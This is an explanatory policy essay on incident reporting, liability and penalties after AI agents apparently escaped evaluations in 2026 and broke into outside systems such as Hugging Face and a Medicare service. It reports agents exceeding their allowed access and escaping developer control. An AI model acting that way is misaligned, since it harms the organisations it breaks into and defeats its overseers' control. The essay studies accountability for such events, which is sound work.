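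### Who should hear first

The victim needs to know most urgently, because it can close the flaw, cancel stolen passwords and check what the agent took. Yet none of the deadlines in the table is for telling the victim. Europe's data-protection law doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach. After an escape, that is usually the victim, which may not know whose agent broke in.

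After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A law could prevent such delays by requiring a short warning to the victim within a day and allowing the developer to send the details later. Wei and Heim think a similar two-stage report to the government may suit serious AI incidents, because officials could decide whether to respond while the company investigates.

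Reporting to several regulators can become a burden. Twenty-two US federal agencies administer at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of events such as chemical spills and railway accidents, then passes each one to the right agency. An AI company would benefit from a single office like this, especially if its agent had broken into computers in several states.

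Victims and outsiders should be able to report to the same office. RubyGems, Hugging Face and independent researchers all had important information about the 2026 attacks before any government did. Aviation shows the value of collecting reports from several places. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, through one central system and at least ten others. California's emergency office must already accept reports of AI incidents from the public as well as from developers.

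Public disclosure can wait until the victim has fixed the flaw, but not indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival developers, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack once OpenAI had disclosed it. A company can withhold trade secrets and working attack methods from a report, but it should still disclose that the incident happened and which company caused it.

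Confidentiality can also prevent governments from helping one another. Some state laws limit how officials can share what companies tell them about their internal use of models, so a warning might stay in a state agency that can do little with it. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. That could have been useful in the Medicare case if the AI Office had known about the break-in in August.

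### Criminal, product and consumer law

Reporting a break-in doesn't settle who is liable for it. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when AI systems act by themselves.

An agent can't be a defendant, and OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's computers. Being careless about where an agent might go isn't the same as intending it to go there. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show that somebody knew an agent was breaking into outside systems and let it continue. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert in June, but the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later, so their decision looks more like poor judgement than a crime. The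 law also lets victims sue, but they too would have to prove intentional access.

A claim for negligence fits these events better. A victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss, but wouldn't have to show intent. Hugging Face could point to OpenAI's warning signs since May. The size and type of the loss would be obstacles. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm in negligence cases, and recovering the cost of a few days' work might not justify suing a company with OpenAI's legal resources.

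EU product liability law goes further by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. A revised directive expressly includes software, but applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asked whether a developer should escape liability just because it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

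The defence makes more sense for a carmaker whose unfinished car is stolen from the factory than for a developer who built an agent, gave it the task and chose the barriers that failed. If courts accepted the defence whenever an escape was unintended, developers with weak security would benefit most. A court could instead require the developer to show that it had isolated and monitored the agent properly. Even then, Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals, for injury or damage to private property or data. The directive would be more relevant to someone whose family photographs an agent had deleted.

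The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Deception may be the easier case to make, because the FTC could compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew. The known victims of the escapes were mostly organisations that hadn't bought anything from the developer, so a law written to protect consumers doesn't clearly cover them.

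In the broadest lawsuit, which doesn't concern a particular escape, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

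Ordering a halt to development would be an enormous step for a court. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose computers no agent attacked. California's attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss in the state's separate suit against OpenAI. A narrower order, such as one to isolate and monitor agents during tests, would be easier for a judge to justify and supervise.

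### Penalties and candour

Using executives' warnings as evidence gives companies a reason to say less about their products' dangers. The FTC's investigation could also give evaluators a reason to say less, because it includes METR. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

Penalties still have some merit. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent. Companies may have improved their security because they knew officials would hear about a failure. But people and companies in many industries give fear of liability as a leading reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to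 report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report for a court case.

Some companies that fear lawsuits also keep fewer records. This would be particularly damaging with AI agents, because the logs are often the only evidence of what they did. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching the logs of old runs. The European code requires companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but a company can't document an incident it hasn't found. Requiring companies to keep the logs of all tests for a year or two would help more.

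A simple calculation shows how a fine for silence compares with the cost of honesty. Suppose an incident will cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business if it becomes public, and a report to the regulator will make it public. If the company stays silent, there is a 25 per cent chance that outsiders will find out, and it will then also have to pay a fine *F* for failing to report. The expected cost of silence, in millions of dollars, is:

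0.25 × (20 + *F*) = 5 + 0.25*F*

California's maximum fine of $1 million brings the expected cost of concealment to $5.25 million, far below the $20 million cost of reporting. The fine would have to exceed $60 million, the EU's maximum for a company with $2 billion in revenue, before reporting became cheaper than concealment. If confidentiality reduced the cost of reporting to $8 million, a fine of just over $12 million would be enough. A better chance of detection would also lower the fine needed. Some real companies would report anyway because they care about their reputation and their staff's opinion of them, but a legislature shouldn't depend on that.

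The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky. Its incident report template states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Officials can presumably still use a report to start an investigation. A stronger arrangement would punish concealment much more severely than an honest mistake that the company reported promptly.

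Aviation has gone further for less serious events. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, runs the system and removes names and identifying details before sharing the information. The FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was accidental, the person reported it within 10 days, and they have no recent earlier violation. The system has received more than two million reports.

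An American railway version of the aviation system, which also used NASA, was much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

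Reports about AI would also be harder to anonymize because there are so few developers. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report about a runway, because thousands of pilots use the same runways. A report about tens of thousands of agents running a cyber evaluation could come from only a handful of companies, and rivals would probably guess which one. The scheme would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

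Protection for reporting mistakes might work best for individual staff. An engineer who had dismissed an alert that later proved important could report the mistake to an office with no power over the company, without fear of being fired or fined. The office could then warn other developers about the same mistake. The company would still have to report any break-in to the victim and the regulator, and could still face penalties. Similarly, aviation's protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.
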